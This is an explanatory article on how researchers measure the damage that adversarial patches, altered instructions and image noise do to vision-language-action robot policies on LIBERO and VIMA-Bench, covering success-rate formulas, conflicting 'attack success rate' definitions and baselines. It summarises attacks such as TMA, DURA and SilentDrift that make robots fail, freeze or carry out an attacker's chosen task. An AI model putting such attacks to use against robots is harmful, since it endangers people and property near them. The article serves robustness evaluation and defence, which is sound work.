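# Measuring how much adversarial inputs degrade robot performance

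## Robots, attacks and the basic measurement

An adversarial input is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning system fail. When the system controls a robot, the altered input may be a camera image, a written instruction or a reading from the robot's own joints, and the failure is physical, such as a gripper closing on nothing or an arm putting the wrong object in a basket. Researchers usually measure the damage by running the robot on normal inputs and again on altered ones, then calculating the drop in its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes the task. Most of this work uses simulated robot arms that move objects around a table.

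### One attempt at one task

Researchers call a single attempt at a task a rollout, or an episode. One instruction in LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks, is "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket". The simulator sets out a robot arm and some objects in a given starting state. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) gave the robot's control program the instruction and a 224 by 224 pixel image from a camera facing the scene. The program they started from returns seven numbers at each step: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it, and one to open or close it. The arm moves slightly, the camera takes a new picture, and the cycle repeats until the soup is in the basket or time runs out.

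A success test then marks each rollout as a success or a failure. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each test as a set of logical conditions on the scene, such as In(A, B) for one object inside another or Open(X) for an open drawer. The simulator ends the rollout as soon as all the conditions hold. The test ignores everything else, so a rollout can succeed even if the arm knocks over a bottle on its way to the basket.

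A robot's control program is called a policy. It is a probability distribution π(aₜ | o₁…oₜ, l), which gives the chance of each action a at step t, given the observations o up to that step and the instruction l. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the typical VLA into three parts: a visual encoder that turns the image into lists of numbers, a language model that combines those numbers with the words of the instruction, and an action decoder that turns the result into movement. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced a VLA with 7 billion parameters, trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations, which several attack papers have since used as a target.

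Most VLAs learn by imitation, with training that adjusts the network until its actions match those in the demonstrations. Some also predict several actions at a time, in chunks. On LIBERO, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA by Kim and colleagues, predicts eight steps of movement from one observation and carries out all eight before it takes in another, so one altered image can affect eight movements.

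### Why errors build up

An image classifier with a 1% chance of error on each of a hundred unrelated photographs makes one mistake on average, and a mistake on one photograph doesn't affect the next. A robot's inputs are not independent in this way, because the policy's earlier actions help determine its later observations, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If the gripper drifts two centimetres to the left, the next image shows a scene that may not appear in any of the demonstrations, and the policy is more likely to err again.

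Wu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Highlighting the Safety Concerns of Deploying LLMs/VLMs in Robotics*, put this into a formula. Let δ be the chance of a wrong action at any step while the robot is still in familiar situations, and let T be the number of steps. Assume the worst, that after the first wrong action every later one is wrong too. The total is then at most

δT + (1 − δ)(δ(T − 1) + (1 − δ)(…)),

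which grows roughly as δT². Wu and colleagues call this a probability, but it can exceed one, and it makes more sense as an expected number of wrong steps. With δ at 1% and T at 100 it comes to about 37 wrong steps, against one for the hundred photographs.

In theory, errors can grow worse when actions are continuous quantities such as distances and angles. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) gives cases in which the error grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system is stable. The problem appears milder when states and actions are discrete, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). Chunking slows the growth. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026), the worst-case factor over H steps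 is 2^H for an ordinary policy, while for chunks of k steps it scales as (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 40 steps, that is about a trillion for an ordinary policy and roughly 59,000 with chunks of eight. A real arm's workspace is too small for errors to grow by such factors, but the direction agrees with experiment. When Kim and colleagues gave OpenVLA chunking and a faster way of generating actions, its success on the longest LIBERO tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5%, a much larger gain than on the short ones.

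Robots can also recover from mistakes. In the same researchers' tests on a real two-armed robot, a VLA called RDT-1B missed the bowl and kept pouring ingredients into empty space, while another, π0, failed to grasp a pepper and tried again. A disturbance at one step may therefore ruin a rollout or not affect its result at all, and the size of the error in a single action poorly predicts which will happen. This is the main reason to measure attacks over complete rollouts.

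### Two test beds: LIBERO and VIMA-Bench

LIBERO has 130 tasks, but attack papers mostly use four suites of ten. In the Spatial suite, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the robot must choose between two identical bowls by their position. The Object suite changes the object to pick up. The Goal suite keeps the objects and their layout the same and changes the goal. The Long suite has tasks with more stages. Kim and colleagues ran 50 rollouts per task, or 500 per suite.

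LIBERO is a widely used benchmark in the field. Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, counted 79 papers reporting LIBERO results in March 2026 alone. They also showed that a high score proves little, by training a small network of about 90 million parameters that receives a code for the task number instead of the written instruction. It came close to the best published scores on three of the four suites.

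| Suite | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | Small network without language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 84.7 | 97.6 | 99.0 |
| Object | 88.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Goal | 79.2 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| Long | 53.7 | 94.5 | 92.4 |

*Success rates in per cent without any attack, from Kim and colleagues and from Jiang and colleagues.*

A zero drop in performance can mean that a policy resists an attack or that it ignores the input under attack. For example, rewriting the instruction would not lower the small network's performance, because the network never receives the instruction.

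*VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIMA-Bench, an older benchmark built from 17 templates for tabletop tasks, each of which can produce thousands of variants. The prompts mix words with pictures, as in "put this into that" with an image in place of each object. Each action is a whole movement, such as "pick and place" with a start and an end position, whereas a LIBERO action is a small shift of the gripper. Some tasks need only one action, so errors have little time to build up. Success is again scored as yes or no. The benchmark has four levels of difficulty, from familiar objects in new positions to entirely new tasks.

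### Where an attack enters and what a threat model states

An attacker can interfere with the loop from camera to arm at several points. With access to the robot's software, an attacker can change the pixels of the image. Without that access, an attacker can stick a printed patch on the table or shine patterned light into the camera. Attackers can also alter the words of the instruction or falsify the robot's reading of its own joint positions. Li and colleagues describe an attack called SilentDrift, which adds small errors to a chunk of planned movements after the policy has produced it. Poisoning the training data differs from these attacks because it changes the policy itself.

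A measured drop in a robot's performance means little unless we know what the attacker could do. Security researchers specify this in a threat model, which *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides into the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without a threat model, a claim that a system is robust cannot be tested, because whoever makes the claim can dismiss any successful attack as unfair. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks in much the same way.

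An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they can see inside the policy, to black-box access, where they cannot. Their capability is usually defined by a budget, such as a maximum change per pixel or a maximum number of edited characters. *VLA-Hijack* (2026), for example, optimised patches on one version of OpenVLA and then tried them on twelve models from three families. Each patch covered 5% of the image, which is a square about 50 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel image.

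Attacks can be untargeted or targeted. In the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an untargeted attack on a classifier aims for any label other than the correct y, while a targeted attack aims for a particular wrong label y*. An untargeted attack on a robot aims to make the task fail, which the ordinary success test can measure. That test is not enough for a targeted attack, which aims for a specific outcome, because a robot can fail its task without doing what the attacker wanted. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) therefore includes a second test, which checks whether the scene ends in the state the attacker chose.

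### Natural variation, random noise and attack

Papers use the word "robustness" for at least three properties. A policy described as robust may cope with natural variation (such as different lighting or a cup in a new place), random noise (such as grain in the image), or inputs that an adversary has chosen to degrade its performance.

Natural variation alone can substantially reduce a robot's performance. In the audit that included the small network, Jiang and colleagues tested a policy called X-VLA on CALVIN, a benchmark that sets five tasks in a row. When they moved the blocks to new starting positions, which were within the range used in training and not chosen to cause failures, the average number of completed tasks fell from 4.17 to 3.14.

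Let s(d) be a policy's success rate under a change d, and let D be the set of changes within some budget. A noise test estimates the average of s(d) over random draws from D, while an attack searches for the minimum. The minimum can't be above the average, so a policy that succeeds under noise may still fail badly under an attack with the same budget. The search may also miss the true minimum, so a policy that withstands one attack may fail under a better one.

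Papers often don't distinguish adversarial attacks from other perturbations. Li and colleagues list VLATest, a tool that generates scenes with different lighting, camera angles and distracting objects, among benchmarks for adversarial robustness. Wu and colleagues define an attack as the worst instruction within a given distance of the original, but on VIMA-Bench they tested a fixed set of rewordings, blur, noise, rotations and white rectangles. The average losses of 19.4% and 29.1% in their abstract come from that set. These perturbations are useful to test, but they were not found by searching for the most harmful input.

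### From game scores to task success

The measurement began with video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play four Atari games from screen images, then altered the images before the policy received them. For each pixel, their method calculates whether brightening or darkening it would do more to turn the policy away from its preferred action, then shifts the pixel that way by at most a small amount ε. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut performance by half or more in many cases. Because 8-bit images store brightness in steps of about 0.004, a change that small is lost when the image is saved, so an attacker would have to write it directly into the policy's input. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also reduced performance, though generally by less. *Delving into adversarial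 attacks on deep policies* (2017), an independent study from the same months, also found that very small perturbations easily fooled such policies.

Huang and colleagues measured the average return (the total reward collected in a rollout) over ten rollouts. Game scores have different scales, so a ten-point loss in Pong is not comparable to a ten-point loss in Space Invaders. As research shifted to robots that follow instructions, task success rate became the usual measure. It runs from 0 to 100% on every task, so it can be averaged across tasks, but it counts a near miss and a wild swing as the same failure.

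The basic measurement compares a robot's clean success rate, from rollouts with unaltered inputs, with its attacked success rate, from rollouts under attack. In a typical example, *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that the VLA π0-FAST succeeded in 85.5% of clean LIBERO rollouts, averaged over the four suites, and in 42.0% under a white-box patch attack called TMA.

*SABER* (2026) defines "attack success rate" as the clean success rate minus the attacked rate, which is 43.5 percentage points here. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) uses the same term for the share of attacked rollouts that fail, which would be 58% here. The policy succeeded 79.2% of the time with a harmless patch in view, so part of the drop may come from the presence of any patch. A stronger attack than TMA might have lowered the success rate further.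 The 43.5-point drop is also an average that includes drops of 72 points on the Goal suite and 22 on Long.

The precision of a success rate also depends on the number of trials. In a suite of 500 rollouts, a single result changes the rate by 0.2 percentage points. Trials on physical robots are slow, so there are fewer of them. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* lists 15 per task condition, so one lucky grasp raises the success rate by almost 7 points.

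## Formulas for the loss of task success

All the usual measures of lost performance start from the same record of successes and failures, but they differ in which rollouts they count and what they divide by. Researchers can therefore report the same experiment as a loss of 30, 33, 37 or 40 per cent without making an arithmetic error.

### One experiment, five measures

Suppose a researcher runs a robot through 100 episodes on clean inputs, then repeats them under attack with the same tasks, starting positions and random seeds. This is a paired design, because each attacked episode has a matching clean one. The robot succeeds in 90 clean episodes and 60 attacked ones, and in 57 of the pairs it succeeds both times.

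| | Succeeds under attack | Fails under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds clean | 57 | 33 | 90 |
| Fails clean | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The attack turned 33 successful episodes into failures and three failed episodes into successes. An attack can turn failure into success because an altered input sometimes pushes the robot out of a bad approach. In *SABER*'s experiments, for example, altered instructions occasionally led to safer or more efficient movement.

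Let S₀ be the clean success rate, here 90%, and S₁ the attacked success rate, here 60%.

| Measure | Formula | Example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate under attack | 1 − S₁ | 40% | How often does the robot fail during an attack, for whatever reason? |
| Drop | S₀ − S₁ | 30 points | How many extra failures are there per 100 episodes? |
| Relative drop | (S₀ − S₁) / S₀ | 33.3% | What share of its normal success does the robot lose? |
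| Retention | S₁ / S₀ | 66.7% | What share of its normal success does the robot keep? |
| Attack success among clean successes | broken episodes / clean successes | 33/90 = 36.7% | How often does the attack stop a robot that succeeded without it? |

Li and colleagues call the relative drop the "performance drop rate". This rate and retention always add up to 100%, so reporting one is enough. Neither is defined for a task on which the robot never succeeds on clean inputs, because the formula would divide by zero.

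The best measure depends on its purpose. Someone whose robot is under attack cares about the 40% failure rate, since a failed delivery does the same harm whatever caused it. Someone deciding whether to pay for a defence needs the drop in success, because a perfect defence would only restore clean performance, a gain of 30 successes, not 40. A researcher studying the attack itself may prefer the 36.7%, which excludes episodes the robot failed without the attack.

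The drop and the relative drop are net figures, in which rescued episodes offset broken ones (33 − 3 = 30). Attack success among clean successes excludes rescued episodes, so it is never smaller than the relative drop. Here it is larger by 3/90, or 3.3 percentage points.

Calculating attack success among clean successes also requires paired episodes. If a reader knows only that success fell from 90% to 60%, the attack could have broken anywhere from 30 to 40 episodes out of 100, since only 40 attacked episodes failed. Attack success among the 90 clean successes is then between 33.3% and 44.4%.

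Even with paired runs, the measure can count failures that the attack didn't cause. Some policies choose their actions partly at random, so a second clean run may fail where the first succeeded. If every run had an independent 90% chance of success, a tenth of the clean successes would fail on a repeat without any attack. The measure would then be 10%, while the drop in success rate would average zero. Using the same random seeds for both runs removes this error only if the policy and the simulator reproduce a run exactly.

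### Points and ratios can rank policies differently

The absolute and relative losses of success can rank two policies differently. Suppose an attack lowers policy A's success rate from 90% to 50% and policy B's from 60% to 25%. B is more robust by absolute loss, because it loses 35 percentage points and A loses 40. A is more robust by relative loss, because it retains 56% of its clean success rate and B retains 42%. A also completes twice as many tasks as B under attack.

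The drop makes B look better partly because B's clean success rate was lower. A policy's success rate can't fall by more than its clean value, so B could not have lost more than 60 points, and a policy that always fails would have a perfect drop of zero. Ratios correct for this, but they become unstable when clean success is low. If a policy succeeds in only four of 100 clean rollouts, one more failure under attack lowers retention by 25 points.

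The same disagreement appears in a test on a physical arm in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. The test used a printed patch in the robot's workspace, with 50 clean and 50 attacked trials on each of two tasks. Success at putting a ranch bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. The bottle task lost more percentage points (60 against 50), but the tiger task retained a smaller share of its clean success (13.8% against 16.7%). One more success under attack on the tiger task, five instead of four, would have raised its retention to 17.2% and reversed the ranking by retention.

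Papers that report failure rates use another ratio, the failure rate with adversarial inputs divided by the failure rate without them. A's failure rate rises from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, and B's rises from 40% to 75%, a factor of 1.9. This ratio makes a good policy look fragile because the original failure rate it divides by is small.

In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested an adversarial patch on three VLAs. Their results show how much the measures can differ.

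| Policy | Clean failure rate | Attacked failure rate | Drop in success, points | Failures multiply by | Success retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 100.0% | 74.7 | 4.0 | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 64.8% | 62.0 | 23.4 | 36% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 46.1% | 31.4 | 3.1 | 63% |

*Averages over the four LIBERO suites, calculated from the failure rates in Xu and colleagues.*

When clean failure rates differ as much as those of OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, the factor by which failures increase under attack mostly reflects how good each policy was to begin with. The patch quadrupled OpenVLA's failures and increased OpenVLA-OFT's more than twentyfold. OpenVLA's smaller increase does not mean it resisted the patch better, because it failed every attacked rollout.

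### Counting delay as well as failure

An attack may slow a robot down without making it fail. To include this, *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* defines a normalised attack success rate, or nASR. It gives each attacked rollout a score between 0 and 1, then averages the scores:

- if the task fails, the score is 1;
- if it succeeds, the score is max(0, T_attack − T_clean) / (T_max + 1 − T_clean).

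T_clean and T_attack are the numbers of steps the robot takes to finish the task without and with the attack, and T_max is the time limit. The fraction is the share of the robot's spare time that the attack uses. The extra 1 keeps the score for a success on the last permitted step just below the score for a failure, and prevents division by zero when the clean run finishes on the last step.

To apply the formula to the 100 invented episodes, suppose the time limit is 220 steps, the paper's limit for the Spatial suite. Every clean success takes 121 steps, and the 57 episodes that succeed both times take 141 steps under attack. Each of the 57 scores 20/100, or 0.2, which adds up to 11.4. The 40 failures score 1 each. The three rescued episodes have no clean finishing time, so the formula doesn't strictly cover them, but they score zero if we treat their clean runs as lasting the full 220 steps.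 The total score is 51.4, so the nASR is 51.4%, compared with a failure rate of 40%.

The result depends on the time limit. With a limit of 520 steps, as in the Long suite, the same 20-step delay would score 20/400, or 0.05, and the nASR would be 42.9% even if the same 40 episodes failed. A difference in nASR between the two suites may therefore reflect their time limits as much as the effect of the attack.

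Because of the max in the formula, time savings don't offset delays. Suppose an attack has no effect, but ordinary randomness makes half of the successful runs 20 steps slower and the other half 20 steps faster. The average delay is zero, but the average score for these runs is 0.1 with the 220-step limit. Repeating the runs without an attack and computing the nASR would show how large this error is.

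In the paper's results, delay can contribute more to nASR than failure does. When the attacker could use only the first ten frames of a rollout to design the patch, the UADA attack caused failure in 12.0% of rollouts on the Long suite and the TMA attack in 32.3%. Their nASR values were almost the same, at 73.3% and 74.3%. For UADA, this means the successful rollouts used about 70% of their spare time on average. An nASR of 73% could also come from a policy that fails 73% of its tasks and finishes the rest without delay, which would be a very different problem for the robot's owner. The score is therefore more informative when reported with the plain failure rate.

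The 12.0% is also difficult to reconcile with other work. The paper defines it as one minus the success rate under attack, and the target was OpenVLA. But without any attack, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of Long rollouts in *Hidden in Plain Sight* and 48.1% in the tests by Xu and colleagues. Taken literally, the definition would mean that OpenVLA failed far less often with the patch than without it. The rate more likely covers only episodes that succeeded without the attack. The delay formula needs that restriction anyway, although the stated definition doesn't include it.

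### What papers call "attack success rate"

The survey by Li and colleagues defines attack success rate (ASR) as the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts. This definition does not specify what counts as a successful attack, and papers have used incompatible criteria.

Many papers on patches, including *Hidden in Plain Sight*, define ASR as the failure rate under attack, 1 − S₁, while *SABER* defines it as the drop in success rate, S₀ − S₁. In the invented experiment, the first formula gives 40% and the second gives 30%. During SABER's training, when the aim is to make the task fail, the attacking program receives a reward only if the clean rollout succeeds and the attacked one fails. This happens in 33 of the 100 invented episodes.

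An attack success rate (ASR) that counts all failures includes those that would have happened without the attack. The tables in *Hidden in Plain Sight* include a row for runs with no attack, and in that row π0-FAST has an ASR of 31.0% on the Long suite. An attack that does nothing would therefore also get an ASR of about 31%. Subtracting the failure rate on normal inputs from the failure rate under attack removes these failures and gives the drop in success rate.

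If a results table has no row for clean inputs, a reader can mistake ordinary failures for the effect of an attack. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) report failure rates for OpenVLA under many kinds of altered input, and write that these can also be read as attack success rates. Their main results table has no such row. Under one type of image noise, modelled on a technique for protecting private data, OpenVLA failed 14.29% of the time on the Spatial suite. Xu and colleagues measured a failure rate of 14.1% on the same suite with clean images. The teams used different numbers of trials and may have used different time limits, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think this noise did any harm.

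*VLA-Hijack* doesn't use the term and instead reports a "failure rate". To make sure that failures came from the attack, the researchers developed their patches on the model with the lowest clean failure rate. This limits the problem for that model, but the clean failures of the other models they attacked still count towards the total.

Other papers restrict the episodes they count. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) studies stickers with misleading words on them, placed around a simulated household robot. Its ASR is the share of episodes in which the robot picks up the wrong object. The rate is 67.8%, or 40 of 59 episodes. Those 59 are the episodes, out of 1,199 in the benchmark's validation set, in which the robot succeeded fully (10) or partly (49) before the attack. This is a sensible choice for studying the attack, since a robot that never reaches the objects can't pick up the wrong one.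 But 40 episodes are only 3.3% of the benchmark, so the rate doesn't estimate how many extra errors the stickers would cause across all the robot's work. For context, the paper mentions that SCAM, a study of misleading text in images, found an average accuracy loss of 26 points. That figure is a drop in accuracy, so comparing it with 67.8% doesn't show which attack is more harmful.

### Measures for targeted attacks

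A targeted attack needs its own test of success, and *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark for comparing attacks, uses three attack success rates, depending on the attacker's aim. If the aim is to prevent the task, the rate is the failure rate, 1 − S₁. If the aim is to freeze the robot, it is the share of trials in which the arm stays still throughout. If the aim is to make the robot carry out a particular sequence of actions, it is the share of trials in which the robot does so. A frozen arm fails its task, but most ways of failing don't involve a frozen arm, so 60% on the freezing measure is a much stronger result than 60% on the failure measure.

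*Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* has a strict definition for attacks that change the instruction. Suppose the user wants the bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate. The attack succeeds only if the altered instruction still reads as the original command, the bowl ends up on the plate, and the original task fails. In symbols, the targeted success rate is

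(1/N) Σ 1[valid instruction, attacker's goal reached, original task failed],

where N is the number of rollouts and 1[…] equals 1 when all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the bowl reached the plate in 12 of the 40 failures in the invented experiment, the targeted success rate would be 12%. The other 28 failures might be dropped bowls or missed grasps.

The attacker's goal must also be within the robot's abilities. The researchers test this beforehand by giving the policy a plain instruction to do the attacker's task. If the policy can't put the bowl on the plate even when asked to, its failure to do so under attack doesn't show resistance. The success rate of the attack again depends on the denominator. If 80 of 100 episodes pass this test and the attack redirects 72 of them, the rate is 90% of the feasible episodes or 72% of all episodes.

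Some attacks aim at a single movement rather than a final outcome. A suitable measure is then the share of time steps at which the robot's action matches the one the attacker chose,

(1/T) Σ 1[aₜ = a*],

where T is the number of steps, aₜ the robot's action at step t and a* the attacker's action. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports such a figure under the name Attack Precision. If actions are continuous quantities, an exact match is unlikely, so the researcher has to decide how close is close enough.

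This measure can distinguish between attacks that have the same failure rate. DURA, the attack that the paper introduces, steers the robot towards a chosen action, while UADA only pushes the robot's actions away from the correct ones. With white-box access in simulation, both made OpenVLA fail every rollout. Both therefore have an ASR of 100%, which doesn't show whether DURA controlled the robot.

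A high share of matching steps doesn't guarantee the attacker's outcome. A robot could match the attacker's actions on 190 of 200 steps and still drop the bowl because it opened the gripper too early. It could also reach the plate by a different path that matches few of the planned actions. Both measures need to be compared with runs without an attack, because an unattacked robot sometimes stands still or puts a bowl in the wrong place, and those failures shouldn't count as effects of the attack.

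### What "reduced by 20%" means

If a robot succeeds in 90% of its tasks and an attack "reduces success by 20%", the new rate could be 70% (20 percentage points lower) or 72% (lower by a fifth). These two readings are close because the robot started near 100%. For a robot that started at 50%, the same readings give 30% and 40%.

*SABER* states in its abstract that the attack reduces task success by 20.6%. Success falls from 93.9% to 73.3%, which is a drop of 20.6 percentage points, or 21.9% in relative terms. The same sentence reports a 55% increase in the length of the robot's action sequences, which is a relative change. Readers would need to consult the tables to learn that the two percentages are calculated differently.

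*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a small textured ball in the scene caused average "success rate drops of 31.2%-39.9%". The paper's symbol for the drop, ΔSR, suggests a difference in percentage points, but the wording could also describe a relative drop. For a policy with 60% clean success, a drop of 31.2% would leave a success rate of 28.8% if measured in points, or 41.3% if relative.

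An increase in failure rate can also be misread as a relative change when it is in percentage points. Xu and colleagues write that their patch raised OpenVLA's average failure rate by about 74.7% "relative to the clean condition", but 74.7 is the increase in percentage points, from 25.3% to 100%. Relative to the clean condition, the failure rate rose by 296%, and the success rate fell by 100% because the robot no longer completed any tasks.

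A paper can fix this by reporting both rates, the number of rollouts, and the unit of the difference, as in "Success fell from 90% (90 of 100 rollouts) to 72% (72 of 100), a drop of 18 percentage points, or 20% of the clean rate." A reader can calculate four of the five measures in the table from the two rates. For the fifth, attack success among clean successes, the paper also has to report how many of the 90 clean successes failed under attack.

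## Baselines: what the attacked run is compared with

A drop in a robot's success rate under attack doesn't show what caused it. An adversarial patch covers part of the image and looks unlike anything in the training data, so an ordinary sticker might do some of the same damage. To separate these effects from that of the adversarial pattern itself, researchers compare the attacked run with other runs, called baselines.

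### A clean run in the same set-up

Researchers need to measure the clean success rate with the same trained model, simulator, tasks and time limit as the attacked run, because a rate copied from another paper can be several points off. For example, Xu and colleagues measured a success rate of 85.3% for the VLA π0 on clean LIBERO runs and 53.9% under their patch, a drop of 31.4 points. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of ordinary changes to LIBERO's scenes, lists a clean rate of 94.2% for π0. Using that figure as the baseline would give a drop of 40.3 points and overstate the patch's effect by 8.9 points.

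Some papers appear to copy their clean rates from earlier work. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, OpenVLA's failure rates without a patch are 15.3%, 11.6%, 20.8% and 46.3% on the four LIBERO suites. Each is exactly 100 minus the success rate that Kim and colleagues had published. New rollouts would almost certainly have differed by a few tenths of a point on at least one suite. When Xu and colleagues ran the same test, they measured 14.1%, 12.0%, 26.9% and 48.1%. The two averages differ by only 1.8 points, so the error is probably small here, but 1.8 points would matter for an attack with a weak effect.

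The attacked run and its baseline also have to use the same tasks. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (Trinh, Akhtar and Azam, 2026) tested OpenVLA-OFT on 16 LIBERO-Plus tasks with rearranged objects. The policy succeeded in 46.2% of rollouts, while the published rate for the full set of 250 such tasks was 77.1%. It failed every rollout on eight tasks and succeeded in every rollout on six others, so the average depended heavily on which tasks were in the sample. A separate sample of 64 tasks gave 66.2%.

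### A harmless patch

A harmless patch of the same size, in the same place, shows how much damage comes from putting anything in front of the camera. *Hidden in Plain Sight* includes this baseline, so its failure rates can be split by cause. Of π0-FAST's 58.0% failure rate under the TMA attack, 14.5 percentage points occurred without a patch, the harmless patch added 6.3, and the attacker's optimisation added the remaining 37.2.

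The optimisation accounts for much less in TMA-NES, the black-box version of the attack, which makes many small random changes to the patch and measures how the robot's actions respond.

| Policy and attack | Failures without a patch | Added by harmless patch | Added by optimisation | Total failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, TMA | 14.5 | 6.3 | 37.2 | 58.0 |
| π0-FAST, TMA-NES | 14.5 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 31.3 |
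| OpenVLA, TMA | 23.5 | 16.0 | 60.3 | 99.8 |
| OpenVLA, TMA-NES | 23.5 | 16.0 | 2.8 | 42.3 |

*Percentages of rollouts, averaged over the four LIBERO suites and calculated from *Hidden in Plain Sight*.*

A reader who compared TMA-NES only with the clean run would attribute the full 18.8-point drop in OpenVLA's performance to the attack, but the harmless patch alone caused a 16.0-point drop. In another test, the TMA-NES patch was developed on a version of OpenVLA trained on real-world data, and the failure rate was 39.3%, slightly below the 39.5% for the harmless patch.

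The averages also hide differences between suites. On π0-FAST, TMA-NES raised the failure rate by 23.2 points over the harmless patch in the Goal suite, but by only 4.7 to 9.2 points in the other three.

This split depends on what the harmless patch looks like. The paper describes its clean patches as "normal-looking", and they appear to be the ordinary pictures from which its own attack, DURA, starts. DURA adds noise to such a picture and then removes it with an image generator, steering each step towards a version that makes the robot take the attacker's chosen action. The harmless patch therefore closely matches a DURA patch, but it is less similar to a TMA patch, which has an irregular, noise-like pattern. Even an unoptimised patch with a strange texture might confuse the robot more than a natural picture would, so some of the 37.2 points may come from the texture.

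The same baseline is missing from some of the paper's evidence that DURA controls the robot. OpenVLA's actions matched the attacker's target in 25.0% of steps without a patch and in 67.3% with a black-box DURA patch. The paper concludes that optimisation, rather than the presence of a patch, makes the robot freeze. But the comparison run had no patch, and a harmless picture might also confuse the robot and make it stand still more often.

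### Random noise with the same budget

Comparing the attack with random noise of the same budget shows whether the attacker's search for a harmful pattern made a difference. Xu and colleagues used noise patches of 50 by 50 pixels, the same size as their adversarial patches, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

| Policy | No patch | Noise patch | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
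| OpenVLA | 25.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 |
| OpenVLA after defensive training | 26.8 | 27.2 | 65.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8 | 14.3 | 64.8 |
| π0 | 14.7 | 19.4 | 46.1 |

*Failure rates in per cent, averaged over the four LIBERO suites and calculated from Xu and colleagues.*

Noise accounts for 21.4 of the 74.7 points that OpenVLA lost to the adversarial patch, and for 4.7 of the 31.4 points that π0 lost. The adversarial patch did far more damage than noise to every policy, so the search for an effective patch added to the damage.

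The second row shows why noise can't replace an attack. The researchers retrained the part of OpenVLA that processes images to respond to patched images much as it does to clean ones. The training patches started as random noise, and the researchers reset them to noise every 1,000 steps. After the retraining, a noise patch lowered the policy's score by only 0.4 points, but an adversarial patch still lowered it by 39.

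Random noise used as a baseline should change the input as much as the attack does. An attack that can change each pixel by up to a fixed amount often changes most of them by the full amount, so the noise should do the same. For an attack on the instruction, the equivalent baseline is random misspellings with the same number of changed characters.

### Ordinary changes to the scene

Researchers can also compare an attack with changes not designed to cause failure. Fei and colleagues altered LIBERO in seven ways and tested ten policies, including several versions of OpenVLA-OFT.

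| What changes | Average drop | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: its distance, position or angle | 62.1 | 19.1 to 90.9 |
| Robot: the starting position of its joints | 60.1 | 44.9 to 87.6 |
| Sensor noise: blur and other image distortions | 39.8 | 9.7 to 70.3 |
| Layout: extra objects, or the target in a new position | 29.7 | 15.2 to 60.9 |
| Light: colour, direction, highlights and shadows | 29.6 | 6.0 to 72.1 |
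| Instruction: a rewording by a language model | 25.3 | 14.0 to 49.7 |
| Background: textures of the room and table | 23.1 | 2.8 to 64.6 |

*Drops in success rate in percentage points, calculated from Fei and colleagues.*

The abstract reports that success rates fell from 95% to below 30% under "modest" perturbations, and some policies fell much further. UniVLA dropped from 95.2% to 4.3% when the camera changed, and π0 dropped from 94.2% to 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. But OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 59.7% of rollouts with a changed camera. Whether the camera changes were modest is also debatable, since they included doubling the camera's distance from the scene and moving it around the scene by large angles.

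Much of the loss reflects gaps in the training data. Training a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with changed cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with changed starting positions.

These results help show how large an attack's effect is compared with that of benign changes. The patch used by Xu and colleagues lowered π0's score by 31.4 points, while the camera changes lowered it by 78.4. The patch still matters, because an attacker can place it on purpose, while the camera may never move. Attacks on the instruction need a similar comparison. SABER's altered instructions lowered scores by 20.6 points on average, less than the 25.3 points for benign rewordings in LIBERO-Plus. This comparison is only rough, because the two studies used different policies and SABER limits the size of its edits. A fair test would apply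 benign and adversarial edits of the same size to the same policies.

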